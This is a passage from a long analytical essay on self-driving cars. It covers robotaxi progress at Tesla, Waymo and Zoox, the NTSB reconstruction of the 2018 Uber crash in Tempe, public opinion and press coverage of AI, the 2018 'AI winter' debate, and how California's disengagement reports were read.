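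In late October, two weeks before Tesla first passed Waymo in Texas, Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest". He was responding to a chart for Austin, which showed that Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 miles without a supervisor in one October week, against a weekly average of 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the chart compared Tesla's latest and best week with Waymo's average from the spring. Nationwide, Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week with no human driver in the second quarter, about seven times as many as Tesla in its best week.

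On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered a total of ten million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether this included miles with a supervisor aboard. The fleet had a little over 1,300 cars. Musk had promised a million robotaxis for 2020. That number is now one of the targets in the pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for him in November 2025.

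Zoox is much smaller. Its vehicles have no driver controls, so it needed an exemption from federal safety rules before it could charge for rides. The exemption came at the end of July 2026 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Until then, Zoox had given free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In September it added its first airport service, according to Williams's *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone* (2026).

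### What would count as arriving

Tesla now hopes to let customers' own cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla would do this by adding those cars to its taxi fleet, and only within the areas where its taxis run. Tesla has also said that private buyers may get the Cybercab, its two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objects that buyers would have no way to use it. If the promise was a private car that drives itself anywhere, the autonomy Musk expected by the end of 2017 is nine years late and has no firm date.

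If the promise was a driverless taxi within a mapped area, the industry has delivered it. Since October 2026, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa has been able to download Waymo's app and call a driverless car.

Brooks's standard is a taxi that operates without human help, and no company has one. He counts three groups of people who help Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers who report a problem. Remote staff give the cars instructions, such as to ignore a dark traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers, who find the jobs through an app called Honk, get around $20 to fix small problems that strand a car, such as a door that a passenger left open.

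An incident Brooks described from November 2025 shows what the remote staff do. A delivery truck was unloading a long pallet outside his house, on a steep San Francisco street, when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at the car to make it back up, and did so twice more when it tried again. After a long pause, it turned around and drove uphill. He infers that the car had requested help and that a person had told it where to go. He thinks a human driver would have understood at once that the truck wasn't going anywhere and turned around.

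California's filings now allow a partial check on the rumor that cars need remote help once every few miles. Waymo reported 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard calculates that this is about 4 for every 100 rides, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles, which is one stop in roughly 200 miles. The average ride with a passenger was 4.25 miles, so if stops are equally common in empty and occupied cars, about one ride in fifty includes one. The count may miss questions that a person answers before the car has to stop. If so, the rumor and the filings could both be right.

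Either way, Waymo has made some progress since Chandler, where a person monitored every ride. Brooks's strict standard is also hard to apply consistently. He contrasts Waymo with his own company, Robust AI, whose warehouse robots have no remote operators and, he writes, "just work". But anyone in the warehouse can take hold of a robot and steer it elsewhere, so these robots get human help too.

The remaining dependence on people is not shrinking quickly, at least over the short period the filings let us compare. Waymo's cars in California needed remote help at the same rate per mile in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

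## Why did the public notice driving more than other uses of AI?

In September 2016, within two weeks of each other, Uber began offering some customers in Pittsburgh rides in self-driving cars, and Google began moving its translation service, which had hundreds of millions of users, to neural networks. Google's translations soon improved a great deal, while Uber never managed to run its cars without staff in the front seats who could take over. Yet in a 2018 survey, most Americans thought that driverless cars used AI and that Google Translate did not.

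### A skill most adults have

Nearly anyone who has sat in a car can tell a smooth lane change from a frightening one. Translation is harder to judge, because a person who needs a translation usually can't read the original. Researchers measured progress in translation with a score called BLEU, which is based on how many short runs of words a machine's translation shares with a human's. A two-point gain that could please a researcher would have meant nothing to a newspaper reader. Executives had also set deadlines for self-driving cars, which hardly anyone had done for translation.

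Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. For one question, they gave each person one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten products used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. Of the people who got the term "AI", 64 percent picked social robots, 63 percent virtual assistants, 56 percent driverless cars, 55 percent smart speakers and 54 percent autonomous drones, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*. Fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon.

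Driving was well ahead of translation but was not the public's most common example of AI. Only about a quarter of the sample, some 500 people, would have seen the term "AI", so the margin of error is roughly four points either way. Within that margin, driverless cars, smart speakers and drones were level, a little behind robots and assistants. All the percentages are probably somewhat low, since some people click through surveys without reading. Even among those shown the term "robotics", only 68 percent picked industrial robots.

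The five products that most people picked have a body or a voice, whereas search, translation, photo tagging and recommendations work out of sight on a web page. This fits a finding in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of polls from around the world, that the public tends to think of AI as humanlike and researchers do not. Another possible reason is that people stop calling a use of AI "AI" once it becomes commonplace, which researchers call the AI effect. Hardly anyone could ride in a self-driving car yet, and this delay may have helped keep the cars in the public's idea of AI, while translation dropped out because it worked and became commonplace.

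People asked to describe AI in their own words rarely started with a product. In July 2019, Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020). The common answers were about computers or robots that think for themselves, learn, or do human tasks. One South Korean respondent mentioned self-driving cars, along with automated production and a convenient daily life, but the paper doesn't list cars among the frequent themes.

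### Tests that anyone could walk past

Most AI research happened indoors, where a failure wasted a researcher's afternoon. Uber tested its cars on public roads, among people who had not agreed to take part. By March 2018 it was testing in Pittsburgh, San Francisco, Toronto, and the Arizona cities of Scottsdale and Tempe. In Tempe alone it had 40 cars and 254 operators, and its cars had driven one 11-mile loop through the city about 50,000 times. It also gave the public free rides until November 2017.

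Uber tested its self-driving cars on roads shared with the public. From September 2016 to March 2018, the cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, not counting the fatal one in Tempe. In 25 of these, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. In two, a passing pedestrian vandalised it while it was standing still. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained these figures from Uber's records for *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

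Still, only people in a few cities could see the cars in person. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 45 percent of respondents said they learned about AI from social media, 42 percent from television reports, and 40 percent from films or TV shows. Only 13 percent mentioned their own experience with products that use AI. For most people, the tests mattered because they gave journalists something to film. Pew Research Center's *Americans' attitudes toward driverless vehicles* (October 2017) called the cars "among the most visible" examples of the coming automation of daily life.

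### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Her death was the first in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB Releases Report on Fatal Self-Driving Accident* (2019).

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. It was dark, but the road was dry and had working street lights. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, just under the limit. It carried eleven cameras, eight radars, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The NTSB reconstructed how the software interpreted the sensor data about her.

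| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Drive along the next lane with the traffic |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Drive along the next lane and stay still by turns |
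| 2.6 | A bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Ride along the next lane with the traffic |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Stay still, so that the car could steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Move into the car's path |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg when she was 350 feet away. Even at the gentlest braking that Uber's software treated as an emergency, the car could have stopped in less than half that distance. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. Without that record it couldn't detect her movement, so it predicted her path from what things with that label usually do. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would move with the traffic, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and the software predicted this only at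 the very end.

Uber's self-driving software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian before one of the company's test cars struck and killed her in 2018. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though its test-car operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

The software determined that Herzberg was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it did not brake then because Uber had programmed it to wait. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, so they limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. At the permitted rate, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the time left. If avoiding a crash required more braking than these limits allowed, the software waited one second so that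 it could check the hazard or the person in the driver's seat could act. It did not warn that person when the wait began.

After the second had passed, the software was designed to brake as hard as the cap allowed only if this would prevent the crash altogether, not if it would merely reduce the speed of impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

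The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. That system switched off whenever Uber's was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system on, varying the walking speed and angle slightly. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. This ordinary safety feature of a 2017 family car might well have saved her life, although the real odds were probably somewhat worse than in the simulations, which assumed that Volvo's sensors worked perfectly.

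Many people took the Uber crash as a sign of how far AI still had to go. They were partly right, because the software failed for several seconds to recognise a woman with a bicycle. But engineers had also decided that the software should discard its tracking data, ignore the possibility of jaywalking, wait one second before reacting, and not brake hard for a crash it couldn't prevent. Those decisions are better evidence about Uber's engineering than about what neural networks can learn.

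### Who was watching the road

Uber relied on the safety driver to handle this kind of emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB reviewed video from a camera facing her and found that she had looked down there for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down six seconds before the crash, just before the sensors detected Herzberg, and looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it.

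She told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her log unusual events, but the tablet's records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The road looks very dark in video from the car, and Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the crash. But at the same spot four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

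People struggle to stay alert while watching a machine do a job well for hours, and Uber made this harder. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Cruise, its rival at GM, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber could have checked on its drivers through the cameras but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, those checks caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

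The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

### What the crash changed

Uber stopped testing on all public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state, and in May Uber closed its Tempe operation. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car. It had rewritten the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, to account for jaywalkers, and to brake without delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

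These were large consequences for one death. The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, about a hundred a day. Human drivers caused most of the fatal crashes, and few made national news. The comparison doesn't show that the attention was misplaced, since Uber had at most a few hundred cars and Americans drive trillions of miles a year. But the death led a governor to suspend Uber's tests within eight days, and no error in machine translation had ever done that.

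People could also associate AI with deadly failures that had little to do with it. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, a Brazilian respondent cited the Boeing 737 Max as a recent bad example of AI. Its two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, began when a fairly simple flight-control program acted on readings from a faulty sensor.

It is less clear how much the Tempe crash reduced trust in self-driving cars. In early 2017, AAA, the American motoring association, found that 78 percent of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The figure fell to 63 percent in late 2017, then rose to 73 percent by the spring of 2018. The Tempe crash probably explains some of the rise, but a fatal crash in California five days later, in which a Tesla was steering itself on a highway, may also have contributed. The Tempe crash seems to have undone much of a recent gain in confidence, though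 most drivers were already afraid before it happened.

Other polls support this. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) cites a 2017 Pew survey in which about 60 percent of American adults were reluctant to bring automation such as driverless cars into their own lives. Some years later, about four in ten favoured driverless taxis and delivery vehicles, and fewer favoured driverless 18-wheel trucks, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars*. In that survey, Pew asked about only three uses of AI: driverless cars, facial recognition by the police, and the algorithms social media companies use to find false information.

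### What the newspapers covered

Newspapers wrote far more about AI in these years than before. Chuan and colleagues found 2,485 articles containing the words "artificial intelligence" in five American newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018. They analysed a sample of 399, drawn in proportion to the number of articles from each year. Four articles in the sample are from 2009 and 142 are from 2018, and about two thirds are from 2017 and 2018 combined. Anyone who first read about AI in a newspaper therefore quite likely did so just as the first promised dates for self-driving cars arrived.

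Business was the main topic in about 35 percent of the articles Chuan and colleagues studied, and science and technology in about 24 percent. Nearly two thirds quoted someone from a company. British coverage was similar. Nearly 60 percent of the articles about AI in six outlets over eight months were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. This sort of coverage suited self-driving cars, because carmakers had launch dates and test fleets to announce. But Chuan and colleagues did not count how many articles were about driving, so their figures show only that AI was getting a lot of attention.

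Lesteven and Thebert (2022) collected more than 2,600 French press articles and 43,000 tweets about autonomous vehicles from December 2017 to May 2018, a period that includes the Tempe crash. Their collection for 2012 to 2017 has 2,200 articles, though these come only from the national press. They found that interest grew steadily, with sharp peaks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) found 2,921 articles on autonomous vehicles in the most visited online outlets of all 27 EU countries over 2024 and 2025. The searches differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that press coverage was unusually heavy in early 2018.

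None of this shows that readers saw the cars as a stand-in for AI, since a person could read many articles about self-driving cars and think of them as news about cars. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) comes closer to measuring the link. The study selected the articles that discussed AI from more than three million that the New York Times had published since 1986, and identified the subject keywords most strongly associated with them in each period. In the late 1980s these included space weapons, because people thought AI might help run President Reagan's missile defence. In the late 1990s they included chess, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. For 2010 to 2015, the first keyword listed is "driverless vehicles".

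This is good evidence that the Times connected driving with AI, and that driving took over a role chess once had. It doesn't show that driving ranked first, because Fast and Horvitz printed an unranked selection from the fifty strongest keywords for each period. The list with driverless vehicles also includes computer vision, prostheses, empathy and doomsday. A keyword could qualify by appearing on only two articles about AI.

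Driving was less prominent in a study that covered a longer period. Opgenhaffen, a media researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, helped analyze New York Times and Washington Post articles from 1985 to 2020, using software to sort them by topic. AI and automation were most prominent in articles about work, art and education. The articles about work may have included some on self-driving cars, given the worry about truckers' jobs, but readers of the two papers would have also read about AI in many other settings.

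The surveys and content analyses suggest that driving was one of a few things people readily recognised as AI, and that it got heavy coverage at the time. Recognition and coverage alone would not have led people to judge AI by the delays to self-driving cars, but experts had encouraged them to do so.

### Experts who tied driving to AI

In September 2016, the month Uber's rides began, a panel of 17 experts published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), a forecast of how AI would change a typical North American city by 2030. They wrote it for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel expected self-driving transport to become commonplace soon, possibly so suddenly that it would surprise the public. They thought it would be most people's first experience of AI with a physical body and would therefore "strongly influence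 the public's perception of AI".

The panel included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. Both later became known as doubters, Brooks about self-driving cars in particular. The panel also included Erik Brynjolfsson, who had used Google's car to show how far technology had surprised the experts, and Astro Teller, who headed the Google laboratory that was building the car.

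One detail of the panel's reasoning was already out of date because, as the panel itself noted in AI100's *Overview*, robots had entered people's houses years before, mostly as vacuum cleaners. But these seem to have changed few people's view of AI, so the panel may have been right that a car would make a much stronger impression.

The panel was predicting what would shape opinion, and it did not say that driving was a good measure of AI. In its overview, it fairly clearly warned against using driving as one. The panel wrote that AI systems are specialised and that each application takes years of focused research, so progress is uneven across fields. Its prime example was transportation, where AI had spread with astonishing speed. By this reasoning, fast progress in cars was little evidence of progress in hospitals or schools, and the same should hold for slow progress.

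Nine months later Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, also linked self-driving to AI. Apple had worked on a car in secret for years, and in a Bloomberg Television interview on 5 June 2017 he said it was focusing on autonomous systems. "We sort of see it as the mother of all AI projects," he said, according to Business Standard. MacRumors' *Tim Cook Says Apple is 'Very Focused on Autonomous Systems'* (2017) reports that he used the phrase again on a call with investors that August.

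Cook was talking about more than cars. In the fuller version quoted in Elmer-DeWitt (2024), *What Tim Cook said in 2017 about Apple and cars (video)*, he first says that self-driving cars are clearly one purpose of autonomous systems and that "There are others". Bloomberg's headline, *Tim Cook Says Apple Focused on Autonomous Systems in Cars Push*, tied his remarks to cars, which was reasonable because Apple's car was the news.

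"Mother of all AI projects" could mean the biggest and hardest project, or the one from which the others will come. Cook seems to have meant the first, because he went on to say that it was probably one of the most difficult AI projects to work on. But a listener could easily hear the second meaning and conclude that a failure in driving would be bad news for all other AI projects. Apple gave up on its car in February 2024, but the hardest project in a field is a rather poor guide to the rest, because easier ones can succeed while it is stuck.

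### The car whose brakes fail

Driving also became the standard example in discussions of AI ethics. In 2016, researchers at MIT opened a website called the Moral Machine, which showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked them whom it should kill. In one case, the car could either stay in its lane and hit two elderly pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill a passenger and her child. The researchers varied the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were people, cats or dogs.

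*The Moral Machine experiment*, published by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues in October 2018, reported about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young varied a good deal by region and was weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries. The participants were volunteers, many of them young men, so the results don't represent the world's population. Still, few, if any, other studies of AI ethics have attracted as many responses from the public.

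Like the test cars, the Moral Machine drew public attention because people needed no technical knowledge to have an opinion about it. Philosophers had argued for decades about whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The self-driving car made the puzzle look like an engineering decision that a company would soon have to make.

The Moral Machine, however, assumes a car that can identify doctors, criminals and pregnant women, and predict with certainty who will die in each case. Seven months before the results came out, Uber's car in Tempe failed to classify Herzberg consistently as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It also faced no dilemma, because nobody else was in danger and braking a few seconds earlier would have saved her.

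## How did late robotaxis become an argument about deep learning?

On 28 May 2018, ten weeks after the crash in Tempe, Piekniewski posted *AI winter is well on its way* on his blog. Five months later, in an update called *AI winter* (2018), he reported that the post had drawn nearly 250,000 views and that Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC had picked it up. Many people had already noticed that self-driving cars were late, but Piekniewski blamed deep learning itself and expected investors to reach the same conclusion eventually.

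### What Piekniewski had to go on

Some of Piekniewski's evidence had nothing to do with cars, and most of that was weak. He counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, one of deep learning's best-known advocates, and found that they fell from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 a day in early 2018. He took this as a sign of fading confidence, but Ng may have been busy. He had a better argument about scale. OpenAI had published a chart of the computing power behind famous AI systems, and Piekniewski pointed out that image-recognition networks had stopped improving much well before they reached a hundred times the computing power of the 2012 network. But he also described ImageNet, the test these networks competed on, as effectively solved, which would have left little room for improvement regardless of computing power.

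Piekniewski thought self-driving cars were deep learning's biggest setback. Tesla's coast-to-coast drive had not happened, and he had heard a rumor that the company tried it and could not get below about 30 disengagements. Musk told investors in February 2018 that Tesla could have done the drive, but only with code specialised for that route. He also expected neural networks to improve exponentially, so that a car that drove badly would suddenly drive well. Piekniewski saw no such exponential improvement, either in OpenAI's chart or in the miles that test cars drove between disengagements.

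Nvidia had promoted the idea that one network could learn to drive by turning camera images directly into driving commands. Piekniewski thought hardly anyone still believed this. He argued that an image contains many thousands of numbers while the matching command contains very few, so a network can easily learn to predict the right command from an accidental pattern in the images.

Piekniewski also had a theory about what the cars lacked. A driver who swerves around a cyclist will say she swerved because she saw a cyclist, but he thought she reacted to an obstacle first and worked out that it was a cyclist later. Evolution has honed such reflexes for a very long time, and because people can't easily put them into words, engineers don't measure them or train their systems on them. This is close to the old argument about the left turn, in which Levy and Murnane doubted that anyone could write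 down the rules for driving, though Piekniewski's doubt was about whether anyone had written down the right tests.

The theory somewhat weakens his forecast for the whole field, though. If driving depends on reflexes that evolved long before language, difficulty automating it is a poor reason to expect difficulty automating translation.

Nine days after the post, Piekniewski published *AI winter addendum* (2018) to answer readers who had objected that AI was already making money. He granted that it had real uses, mainly in image search and speech recognition, but thought current earnings were irrelevant because winters come when returns fall short of what investors expected. He wrote that the "focal point of that investment" was autonomous vehicles, which he considered the least likely application to work. He predicted that every death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of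 venture capitalists willing to invest in AI.

### Ocelots and pogo sticks

In July 2018, *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock* (Brandom, 2018), an article in The Verge, brought the same worry to a larger technology readership. Brandom built it around a distinction between interpolation and generalization from Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who had published a long critique of deep learning that January. A network interpolates when it has seen thousands of labelled ocelots and decides whether a new picture belongs with them. Generalization, which Marcus thought deep learning was bad at, lets a person who knows house cats and jaguars recognise an ocelot for the first time after hearing that it is somewhere in between. Brandom cited a study in which networks labelled the same polar bear as a baboon, a mongoose or a weasel from one video frame to the next, as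 the background shifted slightly.

Brandom asked whether driving is mostly a problem of interpolation. If it is, more miles of data will solve it, as more pictures had improved image search. But nearly every crash involves something unforeseen, and if cars have to meet each surprise as if for the first time, freak accidents will never become rarer. He gave chatbots as a warning. Companies had promised good ones in 2015, but deep learning could not deliver them, and most of the projects had closed.

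Brandom asked Andrew Ng, who sat on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, whether a car could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick even if it had never seen one. Ng thought that many companies' cars could handle one at a crosswalk. For pogo sticks in the middle of a highway, he proposed that companies work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate".

Brooks was so appalled by this remark that he declined to believe Ng had made it, and in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* he attributed it to a "Professor Confused". He pointed out that if governments could get everyone to behave better on the road, they could do so today and prevent some 35,000 American deaths a year without self-driving cars. Marcus drew a conclusion about AI, telling Bloomberg, in a comment quoted by The Outline, that the AI these cars would really need "hasn't yet arrived".

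Ng's suggestion had some precedent, since airport trains run without drivers partly because walls keep people off the tracks. But by making it, Ng conceded that the software had trouble with surprises, even though he had earlier published an essay announcing that self-driving cars were here.

In late August, Eleanor Cummins wrote in Popular Science that self-driving cars were making scientists fear another AI winter, although Piekniewski was the only scientist she named who was predicting one. She also quoted Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, who said that to launch in the early 2020s, companies would have to cut interventions by safety drivers by more than 60 percent every year. He did not believe they were anywhere near that rate.

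### Three premises and a conclusion

Put together, these articles contain an argument with roughly these three premises.

1. Driving is deep learning's flagship application, the one with the most money and attention behind it.
2. Progress in driving is stalling.
3. It is stalling because deep learning copes badly with unfamiliar cases, and this weakness affects other applications too.

The conclusion is that progress in the whole field will stall and funding will collapse.

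Of these writers, only Piekniewski clearly held the whole argument, but readers could easily think that a group of experts believed all of it. Mind Matters' *Self-driving cars hit an unnoticed pothole* (2018), for instance, presented Brandom's article and Piekniewski's post together that July.

Brandom left open whether deep learning could cope with the road, and the disaster he foresaw was for companies that had bet on self-driving cars. Marcus told him that driverless cars were "like a scientific experiment where we don't know the answer". In his own paper, Marcus had argued that deep learning needs help from other techniques if it is to lead to general intelligence, which could be true even if deep learning kept improving at narrower tasks for years. He later treated driving as representative of other uses of AI, predicting in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*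 that automated doctors, virtual assistants and home robots will have the same trouble with rare cases. But that is a prediction about unreliable products, and it could come true even while the industry booms. Moore, as Cummins quotes him, was talking only about the schedule for cars. Brooks agreed with Brandom about the unsolved problems, but he used driving to argue about when machines would match people at everything.

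Piekniewski also cited François Chollet, who wrote the popular deep-learning software Keras. In 2018 Chollet tweeted that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, and that progress was the slowest in five years. The tweet supports the conclusion that the field was stalling, but it doesn't mention cars.

The conclusion also combines a technical forecast with a financial one, and the two depend on different premises. Research in other areas would stall only if the problem holding back the cars also affected other uses of deep learning. Funding could collapse even if the problem were specific to driving, provided that investors had put enough money into cars and blamed AI for their losses. Piekniewski's addendum relies on the financial argument, which is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a theory of what neural networks can learn.

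### Waymo's miles

Sceptics based their claim that progress in self-driving was stalling largely on California's disengagement reports. In February, Piekniewski (2018) wrote in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2018 update* that progress "appears to be plateauing", but added that this was not a strong trend because it rested on one or two data points. He did not repeat this caveat in his famous post in May. In July, Brandom wrote that sceptics already saw a plateau in the reports.

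Waymo's figures mattered most because it drove by far the most miles. The 2015 and 2016 figures come from Waymo (2016), the company's state filing, and the 2018 figures come from Waymo (2019). For 2017, the mileage comes from Waymo's *The world’s longest and toughest ongoing driving test* (2018), and the number of disengagements, 63, comes from The Robot Report's *Self driving cars disengagements* (2018). Each reporting year ends in November. The last column shows when Waymo would have reached 100,000 miles per disengagement if every later year had brought the same percentage gain.

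| Year | Miles in California | Miles per disengagement | Change on the year before | 100,000 miles at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,331 | 1,244 | – | – |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 5,128 | +312% | Start of 2019 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 5,596 | +9% | End of 2050 |
| 2018 | About 1.27 million | 11,017 | +97% | Early 2022 |

The 100,000 miles are only a yardstick. Americans drive roughly that far between minor bumps, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), by the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton, and most disengagements would not have ended in a bump. But the column shows how much a forecast depended on the latest year it included. Someone who looked at the figures in early 2017 could expect driverless cars within about two years. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) celebrated the "four-fold improvement", and a reader commenting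 on *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* was already calculating what would happen if the cars kept getting four times better every year. A year later, the same extrapolation pointed to the middle of the century. Piekniewski's post, Brandom's article and Cummins's article all came out in 2018, when the bad year's figures were the latest available. The next figures, in February 2019, showed that the distance between disengagements had almost doubled.

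Waymo's disengagement rate fell by about 75 percent in 2016, 8 percent in 2017 and 50 percent in 2018, so the company passed Moore's test of a 60 percent cut only in 2016.

The improvement in 2016 was also less impressive than it looked, because the cars had become far less prone to faults but only a little better at driving. Waymo divides its disengagements into two groups. Those in which the computer hands over control because it has detected a fault, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading, fell by 89 percent. Those in which the test driver takes over because safety requires it fell by only 19 percent, from 0.16 to 0.13 per thousand miles.

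The bad year, 2017, is harder to interpret. Waymo was shifting its attention to Phoenix, so it drove 45 percent fewer miles in California, and it was also introducing new minivans with new sensors. The Robot Report lists 13 disengagements for hardware problems that year, and Waymo had listed none for 2016. Without those 13, the distance between disengagements would have grown by about 37 percent, too much to call a plateau. But disengagements for faulty perception or an unwanted maneuver, which best reflect how well the software sees and drives, became more frequent, going from one in about 12,700 miles to one in about 10,100. There were only 35 of them in 2017, so the increase could be chance.

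For 2018, AECCafe's *State reports show that robot cars aren't ready for public roads* counts only the 76 times a Waymo test driver took control, or once every 16,447 miles. It compares this with a 2017 count that isn't limited to driver takeovers, which makes the distance seem to have almost tripled in a year. The fair comparison is with driver takeovers in 2016, which happened about once every 7,700 miles. By that measure, Waymo's cars went about twice as far between takeovers after two years. That is respectable progress, much slower than the leap that excited people in 2017 but much faster than the standstill that worried them in 2018.

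### Why nobody could compare the companies

Companies decided for themselves which disengagements met California's definition and had to be reported. Waymo's drivers took control many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. For the rest, Waymo used a simulator to replay what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and it reported the cases it judged to matter for safety.

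Cruise was more lenient with itself in at least one case. In *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*, Hawkins describes a Cruise car that ran a red light in San Francisco after the safety driver had taken over to avoid blocking a crosswalk. Cruise left the incident out of its report because, in its view, the driver had not taken over for safety reasons and the system had not failed. Apple reported a disengagement about every 1.15 miles, roughly ten thousand times Waymo's rate. Its cars were surely worse than Waymo's, but probably not by that much.

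Averages across companies are therefore nearly useless. Consumer Watchdog's *Robot Cars On Average Required A Human Takeover Every 14 Miles Driven* took its headline figure from the 2018 data. Apple drove about 4 percent of the miles that year but accounted for nearly half of the takeovers that average implies. The imbalance was similar in 2016. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo drove over 95 percent of the miles but had only 124 of the 2,578 disengagements.

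The companies also tested on different roads. Cruise tested mostly in San Francisco, and its chief technology officer thought a minute there was worth about an hour in the suburbs, where Waymo did much of its testing. A company that moved to harder streets would look worse even though it was learning more. California DMV (2019) released the 2018 reports with a warning that it did not intend them for comparing companies or for reaching "broad conclusions on technological capabilities".

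A company's record over several years is more informative, but even this could mislead. The Robot Report (2019) shows that Cruise went from 1,254 miles per disengagement in 2017 to 5,205 in 2018, a fourfold gain. That same year, someone at GM told Reuters that "nothing is on schedule", in an article that Piekniewski quotes, and Cruise's cars had trouble telling whether objects were moving. Cruise then missed its 2019 launch, despite the improved disengagement figures.

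### A year of progress?

Templeton thought the pessimists had misread 2018, and his *Robocar Year in Review for 2018* calls it a year of "much progress". His best evidence was that Waymo had run cars on public roads with nobody in them, which meant its engineers had persuaded the company's lawyers and board to take the risk. Piekniewski had dismissed these runs because the cars kept to a quiet area at up to 25 miles per hour, with people monitoring them remotely. Both descriptions can be true, because a company's first driverless trips are likely to be short, slow and closely watched whether or not better ones follow.

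Templeton said people were disappointed because the public was only now learning what the leading companies had always known, that the work was very hard and that a service would start on a few easy streets and grow from there. None of the companies had serious plans for Level 5. He also noted that people who schedule software tend to name the earliest date they might finish, so the dates slip.

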